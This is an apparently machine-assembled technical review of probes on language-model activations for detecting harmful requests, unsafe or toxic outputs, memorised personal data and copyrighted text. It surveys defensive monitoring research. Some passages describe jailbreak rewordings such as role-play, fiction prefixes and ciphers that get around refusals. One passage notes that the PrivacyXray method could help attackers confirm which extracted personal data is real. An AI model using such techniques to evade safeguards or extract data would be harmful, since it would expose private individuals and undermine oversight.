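# Detecting privacy leakage, toxicity and unsafe outputs from a language model's internal states

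## Internal states, probes and three kinds of unwanted output

A large language model can insult its users, disclose someone's personal data or explain how to commit a crime. Developers mostly guard against this with a second language model, called a guard model, which reads the text and labels it safe or unsafe. Another approach uses the numbers that the first model computes internally as it reads a prompt and writes an answer. Researchers collect these numbers for labeled texts and train a small detector on them. Some also change the numbers while the model is writing to change its output. A common complaint is that each such method works for only one kind of unwanted output, so a detector of toxic language doesn't help against leaks of private data. Whether the complaint is fair depends partly on details such as which numbers a detector uses and what its training labels record.

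### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) puts the number of layers at 12 to more than 100; Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 126. Inside a layer, an attention block gathers information from the current token and the ones before it, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give equations for this which, with the details of each block left out, come to:

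x_mid = x_old + attention(x_old and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_new = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

This running vector is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all previous layers, and as the channel through which the layers communicate. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix to get a probability for every possible next token. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

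An activation, or internal state, is the vector for one token at a given layer. Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a conversation of 500 tokens produces 16,000 activations, or about 65 million numbers. The model must compute all of them to answer, so a detector that reuses them needs little extra computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its simplest detector uses 8,192 operations per token on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Running a separate 8-billion-parameter model over the same text takes about 16 billion operations per token, roughly two million times as many. The comparison excludes training and assumes that whoever runs the detector also runs the model. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van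 Durme and colleagues, 2023) notes that its own detectors are limited by this need for access, since people who use a model only through a company's interface cannot see its activations.

### Probes and directions

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input while the model itself stays fixed. The most common sort is linear:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The term b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b until the scores are near 1 for positive examples and near 0 for negative ones.

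A cruder method needs no such adjustment. The researcher subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples: d = mean(positive) − mean(negative). The resulting vector d is a direction along which the property varies, and d · h measures how far a new activation h lies along it. This method ignores how the numbers in an activation vary together within each group, which a trained probe can exploit, but it is also less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

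Suppose activations had only three numbers, averaging (2, 0, 1) over a set of harmful requests and (0, 1, 1) over harmless ones. The difference is d = (2, −1, 0), so harmful requests tend to have a higher first number and a lower second one, while the third doesn't help separate them. Let w equal d, and let b be −1.5, which gives the point halfway between the two averages a score of exactly 0.5. If a new request produces h = (1.5, 0.5, 3), then w · h = 3 − 0.5 + 0 = 2.5. Adding b gives 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73. A system that flags scores above 0.5 would flag this request, but one with a threshold of 0.9 would not.

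Probing began with image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed throughout the model. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output, with almost no increases between layers. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, applied the idea to whether sentences are true. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained a classifier on the activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. Its average accuracy reached 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama-2-7B, while asking OPT-6.7b directly, with solved examples in the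 prompt, was little better than guessing at random. *LUMOS* (2026) applies the same classifier to multiple-choice questions. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested such truth signals and argues that they rest on superficial resemblance.

Alain and Bengio also found that in a digit-recognition network with random weights, before any training, probes on the inner layers cut the error from 8% to 2%. A successful probe therefore shows that an activation contains usable information, but not that the model uses it.

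### Choosing a layer and combining tokens

Azaria and Mitchell expected the last layers to focus on the next token and the earliest ones on low-level features of the text, and their results partly support this. With Llama-2-7B, the middle layer (the 16th of 32) gave 83% accuracy and the last layer 71%. With OPT-6.7b, the 20th layer was best, but on sentences the model had written itself, the 28th was best. They had no explanation for this difference, but the best layer may depend on the kind of text.

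Researchers usually try many layers and keep the one that does best on held-out data. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 this way. The held-out data should be separate from the final test set, since picking the best layer on the test set inflates the result. The choice of layer can matter little. CH-Wang and colleagues, who looked for statements that a source text does not support, reached 95% of peak performance as early as layer 4. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing a single layer by combining selected numbers from all layers, with more weight on layers whose own probes did well.

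A text has one activation per token, but classifying the whole text requires a single score. One option is to use only the last token's activation, which can include information from all earlier tokens through attention. Another is to average the activations over all tokens. With a linear probe, this amounts to averaging the values of w · h + b, and a short harmful passage may have little effect on the average. If ten tokens have a value of 4 and the other 990 tokens of a long prompt have −1, the mean is −0.95 and the final score is 0.28. Taking the maximum solves that problem, but then one odd word can give a harmless text a high score.

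The best way to combine information across tokens depends on what the probe is meant to detect. McKenzie and colleagues tested probes for conversations in which significant harm might follow, such as medical emergencies. Probes on the last token did consistently badly, and plain or weighted averages did best, probably because the label often depends on the whole conversation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) looked for requests for help with cyberattacks, which were sometimes a small part of a very long prompt. They replaced the weighted average with a maximum so that the rest of the prompt would not dilute the signal. A design that works for a property spread over a text can therefore fail for one confined to a single line, such as a leaked phone number.

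### Thresholds, AUROC and false alarms

The system flags a case when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

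Take an invented probe that produces only three different scores, and run it on 1,000 requests:

| Score | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 9 |
| 0.70 | 50 | 81 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Comparing every harmful request with every harmless one gives an AUROC of about 0.92. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests but also flags 90 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 10%, so half of all flags are wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts the false-positive rate to 1%, but the probe then misses 60 harmful requests. Dividing all the scores by two would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 would no longer catch anything.

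Detection is harder in real traffic because harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the threshold of 0.9 would produce 400 correct flags and 9,990 false ones per million requests.

The invented figures are fairly close to measured ones. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on their test datasets, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. The best language-model monitor caught 55%. They concluded that the probes were not enough on their own where a false alarm directly affects a user, but could serve as a low-compute first filter that passes doubtful cases on for closer study.

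Azaria and Mitchell ran into the threshold problem on sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. Their classifier for the 28th layer had an AUROC of 0.76 but was right only 64% of the time at the default threshold of 0.5, because it scored most plausible-sounding sentences as true. They used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, about 0.88 on average, and accuracy on the other 70% rose to 71%. This required labelled examples of the new kind of text. Kramár and colleagues also set their threshold on separate validation data, by minimising a weighted sum of misses and false alarms that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The right weight for each error depends on the product and its users, and can't be determined from the activations.

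### Steering and filtering

Once a direction is known, a researcher can also push the model along it. The basic steering formula is

h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the strength. A positive α adds more of the property and a negative α takes some away. The model then carries on computing from h′ as if it had arrived there by itself, usually with the same change at every token it writes.

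In the three-number example, v = (2, −1, 0) and α = −0.5 turn (1.5, 0.5, 3) into (0.5, 1, 3), and the probe's score drops from 0.73 to 0.18. This α happens to remove the direction entirely, leaving v · h′ = 0. Some methods do this deliberately by computing a separate α for each activation, α = −(v · h)/(v · v). The arithmetic guarantees the lower score, so the drop is not evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour. Testing that requires checking the text the model then writes.

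Filtering acts when an output is flagged and doesn't change the model's activations. Kramár and colleagues describe a system that takes some protective measure, instead of continuing the answer, whenever the probe's score passes the threshold. Azaria and Mitchell propose deleting a sentence that their classifier marks as false and generating another, with the deleted words made less likely. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest rejecting an answer, or just its beginning, and sampling again. A filter's mistakes affect only the answers it misjudges. Steering that is always on also changes harmless answers, so it may lower quality overall. A developer can combine the two by steering only after a flag.

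### Toxicity, privacy leakage and unsafe output

Toxicity means insulting, hateful or threatening language. Researchers usually measure it with a text classifier, so calling a text "toxic" in an experiment often means that the classifier gave it a high score. A probe trained on those scores will tend to repeat the classifier's errors.

Privacy leakage takes two forms. In memorised leakage, the model outputs true personal data or protected text that it learned in training, such as a real person's phone number from an old web page. A made-up number in the same format is not a leak, and distinguishing it from a real one requires checking the training data or the facts. In contextual leakage, the data are in the model's context, the material supplied for the current task, and the model discloses them to someone who should not receive them. For example, an assistant with access to a patient's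 file may tell the patient the diagnosis, but giving the same sentence to the patient's employer would be a leak.

An unsafe output is a response that gives harmful help, such as working instructions for breaking into a company's network. These instructions can be polite, and a refusal that insults the user is toxic but not unsafe. Toxicity depends largely on wording. Memorised leakage depends on what the training data contained, contextual leakage on who is reading, and unsafe output on what the text enables someone to do. There is no obvious reason to expect one direction in activation space to track all of these, though some signals may overlap.

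### What a detector predicts

Detectors also differ in the part of an exchange that they are about.

| Target | What the label records | Activations used |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Whether the prompt asks for something harmful | Prompt |
| User's intent | What the user means to do with the answer | Prompt and earlier conversation |
| Response about to be written | Whether the coming answer will be unsafe, toxic or a leak | Prompt, often its last token |
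| Text already written | Whether the words so far are unsafe, toxic or a leak | Response, token by token |

Intent is the hardest of these to detect. Kramár and colleagues note that requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble common requests from people who defend computer systems. If an attacker and a defender type the same words in the same context, the model computes the same activations, so no probe on those activations can tell the two people apart. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as the rest of the conversation or the account's history.

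Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next. A probe applied before the model responds can therefore at best estimate how often the answer will be unsafe. A detector that works on the text already written can assess the actual answer, but it acts later. CH-Wang and colleagues score each token as the model produces it, and Jiao and colleagues average over the tokens so far. Either method would let a system stop an answer midway, though the user may already have seen part of it.

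Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, describe a case in which two of these targets have different correct answers. A user asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model declined. A probe for harmful requests scored the exchange at 0.998, while a second probe, trained to predict an unsafe response from the prompt alone, scored it at 0.069. Both scores were right, since the request was harmful but the response was safe. The first score would be a hit for a company that wants to know who is asking for such material, but a false alarm for one that wants to know when its model misbehaves.

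## Experiments that detect harmful requests and responses

In most experiments on harmful content, researchers train a detector on texts labelled harmful or harmless, then compare it with guard models on held-out texts. The usual guard models are Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the Allen Institute's WildGuard, which are all general-purpose language models fine-tuned on labelled examples.

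A probe's high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it when it refuses or complies. The score also applies only to texts like those in the test set.

### Combining several layers

Jiao and colleagues call their detector SIREN. They built it on four general-purpose models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, because Meta and Alibaba had made guard models from these same four. Their measure is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flags that are right and R is the share of harmful texts that the detector flags. They compute it for the harmful and the harmless class and take the average. The construction has five steps:

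1. Run each text through the model and, at every layer, average the activations over the text's tokens.
2. Train a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes most weights towards zero.
3. Divide the size of each weight by the layer's total and keep the largest shares until their sum passes a threshold η. If the shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and η is 0.7, the first two numbers stay.
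4. Multiply the numbers kept from each layer by α = (f − f_min)/(f_max − f_min), where f is the F1 score of that layer's probe on validation data. The best layer gets α = 1. The worst gets 0 and drops out.
5. Join everything into one list and train a small neural network on it.

Jiao and colleagues call the numbers left after step 3 "safety neurons", though the experiments don't test whether the model relies on them. In Llama-3.2-1B, only 571 of 32,706 numbers were enough for an average F1 of 84.0, and 4,214 gave 85.8.

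The training and test texts come from seven public datasets with 236,528 examples in all, some of them prompts and some responses. SIREN therefore covers two of the four targets, harmful requests and text already written, with a single classifier. It takes its labels from the datasets, and where a dataset distinguishes several kinds of harm, Jiao and colleagues merge them into one unsafe class. The average F1 scores were:

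| Underlying model | SIREN | Guard model built from it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

Qwen3Guard stayed ahead on two of the seven datasets, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. Much of SIREN's performance comes from combining layers. On Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probe, from the middle of the model, scored only about 79, below the guard model. The weighting in step 4 adds only about 1.3 points on the two smallest models. The rest of the gain must come from joining the layers and from the neural network at the end, but the experiments don't separate these two.

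Another reason to use several layers is that a probe on a single layer can miss reworded prompts. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (2026), Liu, He and colleagues trained a probe on the last token's activation at each layer of several Llama and Qwen models. They then altered harmful prompts in many ways, such as turning them into role-play or adding a prefix that presents the request as fiction. No layer's probe caught every version. In Qwen3-4B, probes on the early layers caught prompts with the fiction prefix, but those on the last layers mostly missed them.

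The Sentinel detector combines layers whose probes fail on different prompts. It considers layers in order of probe AUROC, from highest to lowest, and adds a layer only if its pattern of scores across the altered prompts differs enough from those of the layers already chosen. This selects five to eight layers, and a small network classifies their joined activations.

Sentinel detects harmful requests, but its harmful training examples are all of one narrow kind. They are 1,000 sexually explicit descriptions generated from images. The harmless examples are 1,000 domestic scenes that an OpenAI model wrote to match the explicit descriptions in structure. Each text is labeled only by which of the two collections it came from. Sentinel's accuracy averaged 0.91 to 0.94 across four test sets, depending on the underlying model, compared with 0.58 for Llama-Guard-3-8B. Three of those sets consist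 of sexual or otherwise graphic prompts. On the fourth, which mixes tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, Sentinel's AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.78, below the 0.84 of an ordinary text classifier for sexual content.

Sentinel also flagged 91% of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get round a model's refusals. The set appears to contain no harmless prompts, so this result doesn't establish that Sentinel generalises from sexual content to illegal instructions. A detector that flagged everything unlike a domestic scene would have done just as well.

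Liu and colleagues argue that jailbreaks often succeed even though the model's middle-layer activations still carry signs of a harmful request. In their tests, rewording the requests cut refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of mid-layer probes by only 6%. They acknowledge that a successful probe doesn't establish whether the model would normally use that information to refuse.

### Spending more computation on doubtful cases

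In a linear probe, a higher value of any one number always pushes the score the same way. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add terms in which the numbers multiply one another, so that the effect of one can depend on the others. With only pairs, the score is

s = b + w · h + Σ W_ij h_i h_j

where h is the activation averaged over the prompt's tokens and the sum runs over all pairs i, j. Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 numbers in each activation, so W would need 28.9 million weights. Terms for triples would need 155 billion. Oldfield and colleagues therefore build each degree k from 64 learned directions u, each with its own weight λ:

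s_n = b + w · h + Σ_(k=2 to n) Σ_(r=1 to 64) λ_kr (u_kr · h)^k

Multiplying out the power k gives the intended products of k numbers with far fewer weights. When n = 1, the formula is the ordinary linear probe. The largest version in the main experiments, n = 5, has about 1.4 million weights on Gemma-3-27B.

The researchers fit the linear probe and freeze it, then fit the second-degree terms on top and freeze those, and continue up to the fifth degree. Each shortened version is therefore a usable classifier, so the system can stop early. It computes σ(s) after each degree and stops if the result is at most τ or at least 1 − τ. Otherwise, it adds the next degree.

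With τ = 0.1, the system immediately flags a request with a linear score of 3, because σ(3) ≈ 0.95. For a request with a linear score of 0.4, σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60 is too uncertain, so the system computes the second-degree terms. If they add −1.1, the total is −0.7, and σ(−0.7) ≈ 0.33 is still too uncertain. If the third-degree terms then add −1.8, the total is −2.5 and σ(−2.5) ≈ 0.08, so the system passes the request as harmless without computing the fourth- and fifth-degree terms.

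Oldfield and colleagues tested this on harmful requests only, with WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to deceive a filter. The extra terms helped, though not by much:

| Model | Linear probe (F1) | Fifth-degree polynomial (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.2 | 84.5 |

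Early stopping often matched the full polynomial's performance while using only slightly more compute on average than the linear probe. The polynomial's advantage over the linear probe was larger for some kinds of harm than the averages suggest. On Gemma-3-27B, it was almost 10% more accurate for requests about individuals' private information and for requests involving social stereotypes. The private-information result still concerns harmful requests, not leaks in the model's answers.

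McKenzie and colleagues use the extra computation to run a second language model instead. Their probe scores every conversation. The system then sends the conversations with scores closest to the median to the language model and averages the two scores for each. The combination did better than either part alone at a range of compute budgets, even when the second model had only 1 billion parameters and was less accurate than the probe. This suggests that the two make different mistakes.

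The rule for choosing doubtful cases may not work in real use. Half of the conversations in these test sets were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the two classes. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the median would be an ordinary conversation, and the system would need a different rule.

The "high-stakes" label covers a patient's medical question as well as a dangerous request, so it does not exactly match any of the four targets. GPT-4o assigned the labels and wrote the roughly 8,000 training examples. In an online summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels in 86.7% of cases, and with one another in 77.6%. Using 32 labelled examples from the intended setting raised the probe's mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and using 256 raised it above 0.97, better than a prompted 70-billion-parameter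 Llama. One of the probe's mistakes was rating "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes.

### Detecting harm while the model writes

Alarming words are a particular problem for detectors that score an answer token by token. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that detect help with chemical and biological weapons. Chemists and biologists use the same terms as attackers, so a probe that depends on a few very high token scores will flag both groups.

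To address this, they average the token scores over windows of 16 tokens and, during training, use the mean of the eight highest windows as the score of the whole exchange. For harmless examples, they add a penalty when the scores vary a lot within the most suspicious passages. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so all eight high windows can come from a single run of 23 tokens.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC on two biological test sets rose only from 0.974, for an earlier streaming probe, to 0.982 for the new probe, but the share of harmful exchanges caught at a false-positive rate of 1% improved by 35.55%. The choice of harmless texts also made a large difference. On a version of AUROC that considers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, the new probe scored 96% on the set that combines attack attempts with harmless everyday chats, and 68% on the set where both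 the harmful and harmless conversations are about biology.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges between a user and an assistant, so the probe covers both harmful requests and text the assistant has already written. For the chemical experiments, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 without the usual training to avoid harm wrote the harmful and harmless training questions. The harmful test cases came from people who had tried to get past a model's safeguards.

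He and colleagues also found that probes worked better on the outputs of the feed-forward blocks than on the residual stream, where they are usually attached. The improvement was up to 12 points in the chemical tests.

These probes do not respond to spelling alone. He et al. fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to understand five ciphers that scramble or replace letters. Before fine-tuning, a probe trained on plain text did little better than guessing on enciphered requests, with an AUROC of about 0.6. After fine-tuning, the same probe reached about 0.99 without being retrained. The enciphered requests shared no recognisable words with the probe's training texts, so the probe must have used something the model computed while deciphering them. A probe can still rely on the topic or vocabulary of the deciphered text, which needs separate tests.

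SIREN can also classify text as it is generated, without retraining. Jiao and colleagues tested it on reasoning that other models had written in response to harmful prompts. Human annotators had marked the passage where each piece of reasoning became unsafe. By the end of that passage, and at every later point up to 256 tokens after it, SIREN had caught more cases than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model built for streaming. The test included only unsafe reasoning, so it did not measure the false-positive rate.

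*AERIC* (2026) has a more ambitious aim, which is to raise the alarm before the harmful part of an answer begins. It concentrates on harm without harmful wording, such as a kind and fluent reply that gives dangerous medical advice. At each token the detector computes

g = f − αc + βr

The term f estimates whether harmful text will start within the next 16 tokens. The researchers trained it on answers with the starting point marked. The term c is high for safe and supportive replies and lowers the score, because an emotional conversation is not necessarily dangerous. The term r depends on how far the current activation has moved from a summary of the prompt's activations, and training pushes it higher for an unsafe reply than for a safe reply to the same prompt. All three terms are linear, with 387 trained weights in total. To smooth the score, the detector adds 0.3 times the new score g to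 0.7 times the previous smoothed score, and it raises a flag when the sum reaches a threshold.

*AERIC*, tested with Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B as underlying models, did modestly better than the guard models. On DiaSafety, a set of 1,094 dialogue responses, its AUROC was 0.71 with Qwen3-8B and 0.72 with Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 0.68 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 0.69 for WildGuard. On 550 pieces of good and bad advice, it was 0.86 and 0.83, compared with 0.82 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The confidence intervals overlap. The term for supportive replies mattered most on the advice set, where it raised the AUROC with Qwen3-8B from 0.69 to 0.84. All these figures use the score at the end of a complete response, so they measure how well the method detects harmful responses already written and don't measure whether it can anticipate them.

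To test early warning, the researchers used 904 harmful prompts and instructed the models to answer without refusing. On one set of 320 prompts, with Qwen3-8B, the detector raised an alarm within 64 tokens for 64% of prompts, compared with 11% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. This gap is hard to interpret because the researchers chose a threshold for their own detector that allowed false alarms on up to 10% of safe texts, but left the guard models at their default settings. The test also included no harmless prompts, so it could not measure false alarms. In addition, about nine in ten of the alarms came within the first eight tokens, when so little of the answer had been written that the detector may have been responding to the harmful request.

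### What the comparisons with guard models measure

SIREN was trained on the training portions of the same seven datasets that supplied its test texts. The guard models had already been trained on their own data, with their own definitions of unsafe content. Part of SIREN's lead may therefore come from having learned how these datasets label text. Oldfield and colleagues raise the same caveat about their comparison, in which the polynomial probe scored 88.5 on WildGuardMix and Llama-Guard-3-8B scored 76.9.

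Labelling standards differ enough to affect measured accuracy. When Oldfield and colleagues ran their WildGuardMix probes on ToxicChat, more than half of the polynomial probe's flags were wrong according to ToxicChat's labels. One of the supposed false alarms was "Show me some bikini wallpapers", which they thought reasonable to flag. Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B and got an F1 of 87.1, ten points higher than the guard model's own verdicts and close to the 86.3 from the general-purpose Llama. The guard model's activations thus contained the information needed to match the labels, even where its verdicts did not match them.

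He et al. made a fairer comparison by fine-tuning a language model as a classifier for each of their tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe and the classifier both scored 82% on biology, using their measure for low false-positive rates. The probe scored higher on chemistry (76% to 66%) and lower on the high-stakes data of McKenzie et al. (67% to 74%). The probe had 262,000 weights, while the classifier added about 90 million. These results suggest that a probe can compete with a much larger classifier, but that which one is better depends on the task.

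A detector like SIREN puts several kinds of harm into one unsafe class. It can therefore score well on average while detecting one rare kind poorly, and the operator can't tell from a flag which kind of harm is present. A company that wants to block weapons instructions but refer threats of self-harm to a counsellor needs to know which of the two it has found. Jiao and colleagues leave separate categories to future work.

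SIREN's advantage in computation is clearer, but it is mainly in training. SIREN has 14 million trainable parameters on Qwen3-4B, about 250 times fewer than the guard model, and training takes six hours on one A100 processor. When SIREN runs, it still needs the activations of the whole 4-billion-parameter model. Jiao and colleagues estimate that guard models need four times as much computation per text, but their formula treats the guard model's four passes as equal in computation. The first pass processes all 128 tokens of the input and the next three process one token each, so the guard model processes only 131 tokens to SIREN's 128.

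A detector can match the millionfold reduction in compute reported by McKenzie and colleagues only if it shares the model already answering the user. *AERIC* reports timings for such a detector on 63 harmful prompts, with Qwen3-8B generating answers of up to 64 tokens. The detector added 2.3% to generation time, compared with 79% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. ShieldGemma and WildGuard, which rechecked the text after every eight tokens, added 159% and 217%.

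## Experiments that detect privacy leakage

Privacy studies test detectors for different things, whereas studies of harmful content have roughly the same target. One privacy detector estimates whether the phone number a model has just written is a real one from its training data. Another estimates whether the model is about to copy a passage from a novel, and a third flags users who are trying to get information they shouldn't receive. Each task uses different labels, so a high score on one is no evidence about the others.

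### Recalled personal data

A model fine-tuned on customer or patient records may later repeat them. A filter that looks for digits in the right format can't distinguish a real phone number from an invented one. In *PrivacyXray*, He, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to tell the two apart using the model's internal states.

Privacy law restricts the sharing of real records, so researchers invented 5,000 people and gave each of them 16 types of data, such as an address, a bank account number, a diagnosis, a prescription and flight details. They wrote five differently worded questions for each item, which made 400,000 pairs of questions and answers. They then fine-tuned five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 15,000 private examples. The models got every question wrong before this training and between 34% and 78% right afterwards, depending on the model. The researchers labelled an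 answer as a leak if it matched the invented record and as a non-leak if it didn't, so the mixture of right and wrong answers gave them examples of both.

The detector starts from the activations at the point where the model produces the first token of its answer. It multiplies the activation at every layer by the matrix that the model normally applies only after the last one:

p_l = softmax(U h_l)

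Here h_l is the activation at layer l, U is the matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For Llama-3-8B, this gives 32 rankings of possible first tokens, one per layer. The detector uses four measures:

1. Similarity between layers. The detector compares the top-ranked tokens of one layer with those of the next, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings (the vectors that the model assigns to tokens). For vectors u and v this is (u · v)/(|u||v|), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.
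2. Similarity within a layer, which is the same calculation for tokens next to each other in one layer's ranking.
3. Token probabilities, meaning the probabilities of the top-ranked tokens at every layer.
4. Sentence probabilities, meaning the lowest, highest and average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its whole answer.

A small neural network processes each measure, and a final one combines the results. The method uses all layers because the final layer alone can make a wrong answer look better remembered than a correct one. In one example, the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B gave a correct email address. The same first token ranked highest in each of the last five layers, with a probability above 0.97 until the final layer, where it fell to 0.45. In another, the model gave a wrong phone number. The first token had a probability of 0.90 in the final layer, but other tokens had ranked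 higher in earlier layers.

PrivacyXray's accuracy averaged 92.69% over the five models, ranging from 90.9% to 95.5%. Accuracy was lower for short answers, at 85% to 89% for those of one to three tokens, compared with 95% to 99% for those of more than 20. Azaria and Mitchell's true-or-false classifier, retrained on the same data, averaged 87.8%. The best competing method, which estimates a model's uncertainty by sampling several answers, averaged 88.3%. Researchers designed both of these methods to catch false statements, but they came within five points of PrivacyXray, which was designed for privacy.

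The negative examples probably explain this. PrivacyXray learned only from correct and incorrect answers to questions about personal data. Some of the fine-tuning mixtures also included questions about Wikipedia passages, but the detector's negative examples did not, so nothing in its training teaches it to distinguish a private fact from a public one. When He, Lu and colleagues ran the method on a mixture of real email addresses and plain facts, it still reached 77% to 91%, depending on the model. They take this as a sign that the method generalises, but it also suggests that the detector responds to successful recall of any kind, in which case it would flag the correct capital of France as readily as a correct bank account number. The experiments don't measure false alarms on ordinary conversation. A working system would need another component to pick out the answers that contain personal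 data, and could then use PrivacyXray to estimate which of those are true.

He, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could also use their method, for example to judge which of the possible phone numbers they have extracted from a model are real. A reduced version that uses only the probabilities of the output tokens, and so needs no access to activations, was 84% to 87% accurate on models fine-tuned with different amounts of data.

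The detector was less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of data. It averaged 79.5% on phone numbers, bank accounts and appointment dates when these were left out of training, and 68.4% on jobs, diagnoses and prescriptions. The researchers also asked Llama-3-8B and Gemma-9B, without fine-tuning them on private data, 100 questions about real people's publicly available details, and the detector averaged about 69% on both models. These lower figures are the relevant ones for a company auditing a model whose training data it has never seen.

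After fine-tuning, Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.4% to 25.9% and Phi-3's from 78.1% to 25.6%, about what random guessing gives. The difference between recall and invention may be sharper in such damaged models than in one that a company would release. PrivacyXray leaves the model unchanged, unlike methods that find and edit the neurons that store private data.

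### Protected text

A detector could also estimate the risk before the model has written anything. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ISACL*, do this for copyrighted books. They gave Llama and Mistral models passages from well-known fiction and had them continue the text. The detector averages the last layer's activations over all the tokens of the passage and feeds the result to a small neural network. If the network flags the passage, the system can stop before the user sees any output.

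The labels come from comparing the model's continuation with the book's real one. Rouge-L scores the match by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Suppose the book continues "the old man rowed home alone" and the model writes "the man rowed slowly home". The shared sequence is "the man rowed home", which is four of the book's six words and four of the model's five. With 4/6 as recall and 4/5 as precision, the F1 score is 0.73.

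Zhang and colleagues ranked the passages by this score. They labelled the top 10%, 20% or 30% as leaks and an equal share at the bottom as safe, and discarded everything in between. Even the widest split therefore leaves out 40% of the passages, and these are the hardest to classify. A system in use would have to judge them too. The labels are also relative: the top 30% count as leaks whatever their actual scores. Accuracy on the three splits was:

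| Model | Top and bottom 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.5% | 78.1% | 73.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 91.8% | 82.5% | 78.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 98.0% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 91.8% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

The paper's headline range of 91.88% to 95.05% applies only to the 70-billion-parameter model. Still, for every model, the detector based on activations did better than asking the model directly whether a continuation was likely to leak, which gave the right answer only 50% to 64% of the time. With Llama-3.1-8B, the detector took 0.06 seconds per passage, compared with 0.43 seconds to generate a continuation and check it against the book.

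A second version also looks up the passage in a database of protected texts and gives the classifier a vector representing the real continuation. This raised accuracy by up to seven points. However, the database contained every test passage, so the lookup always succeeded. That could be realistic for known books, using a publisher's catalogue, but not for text that nobody has indexed.

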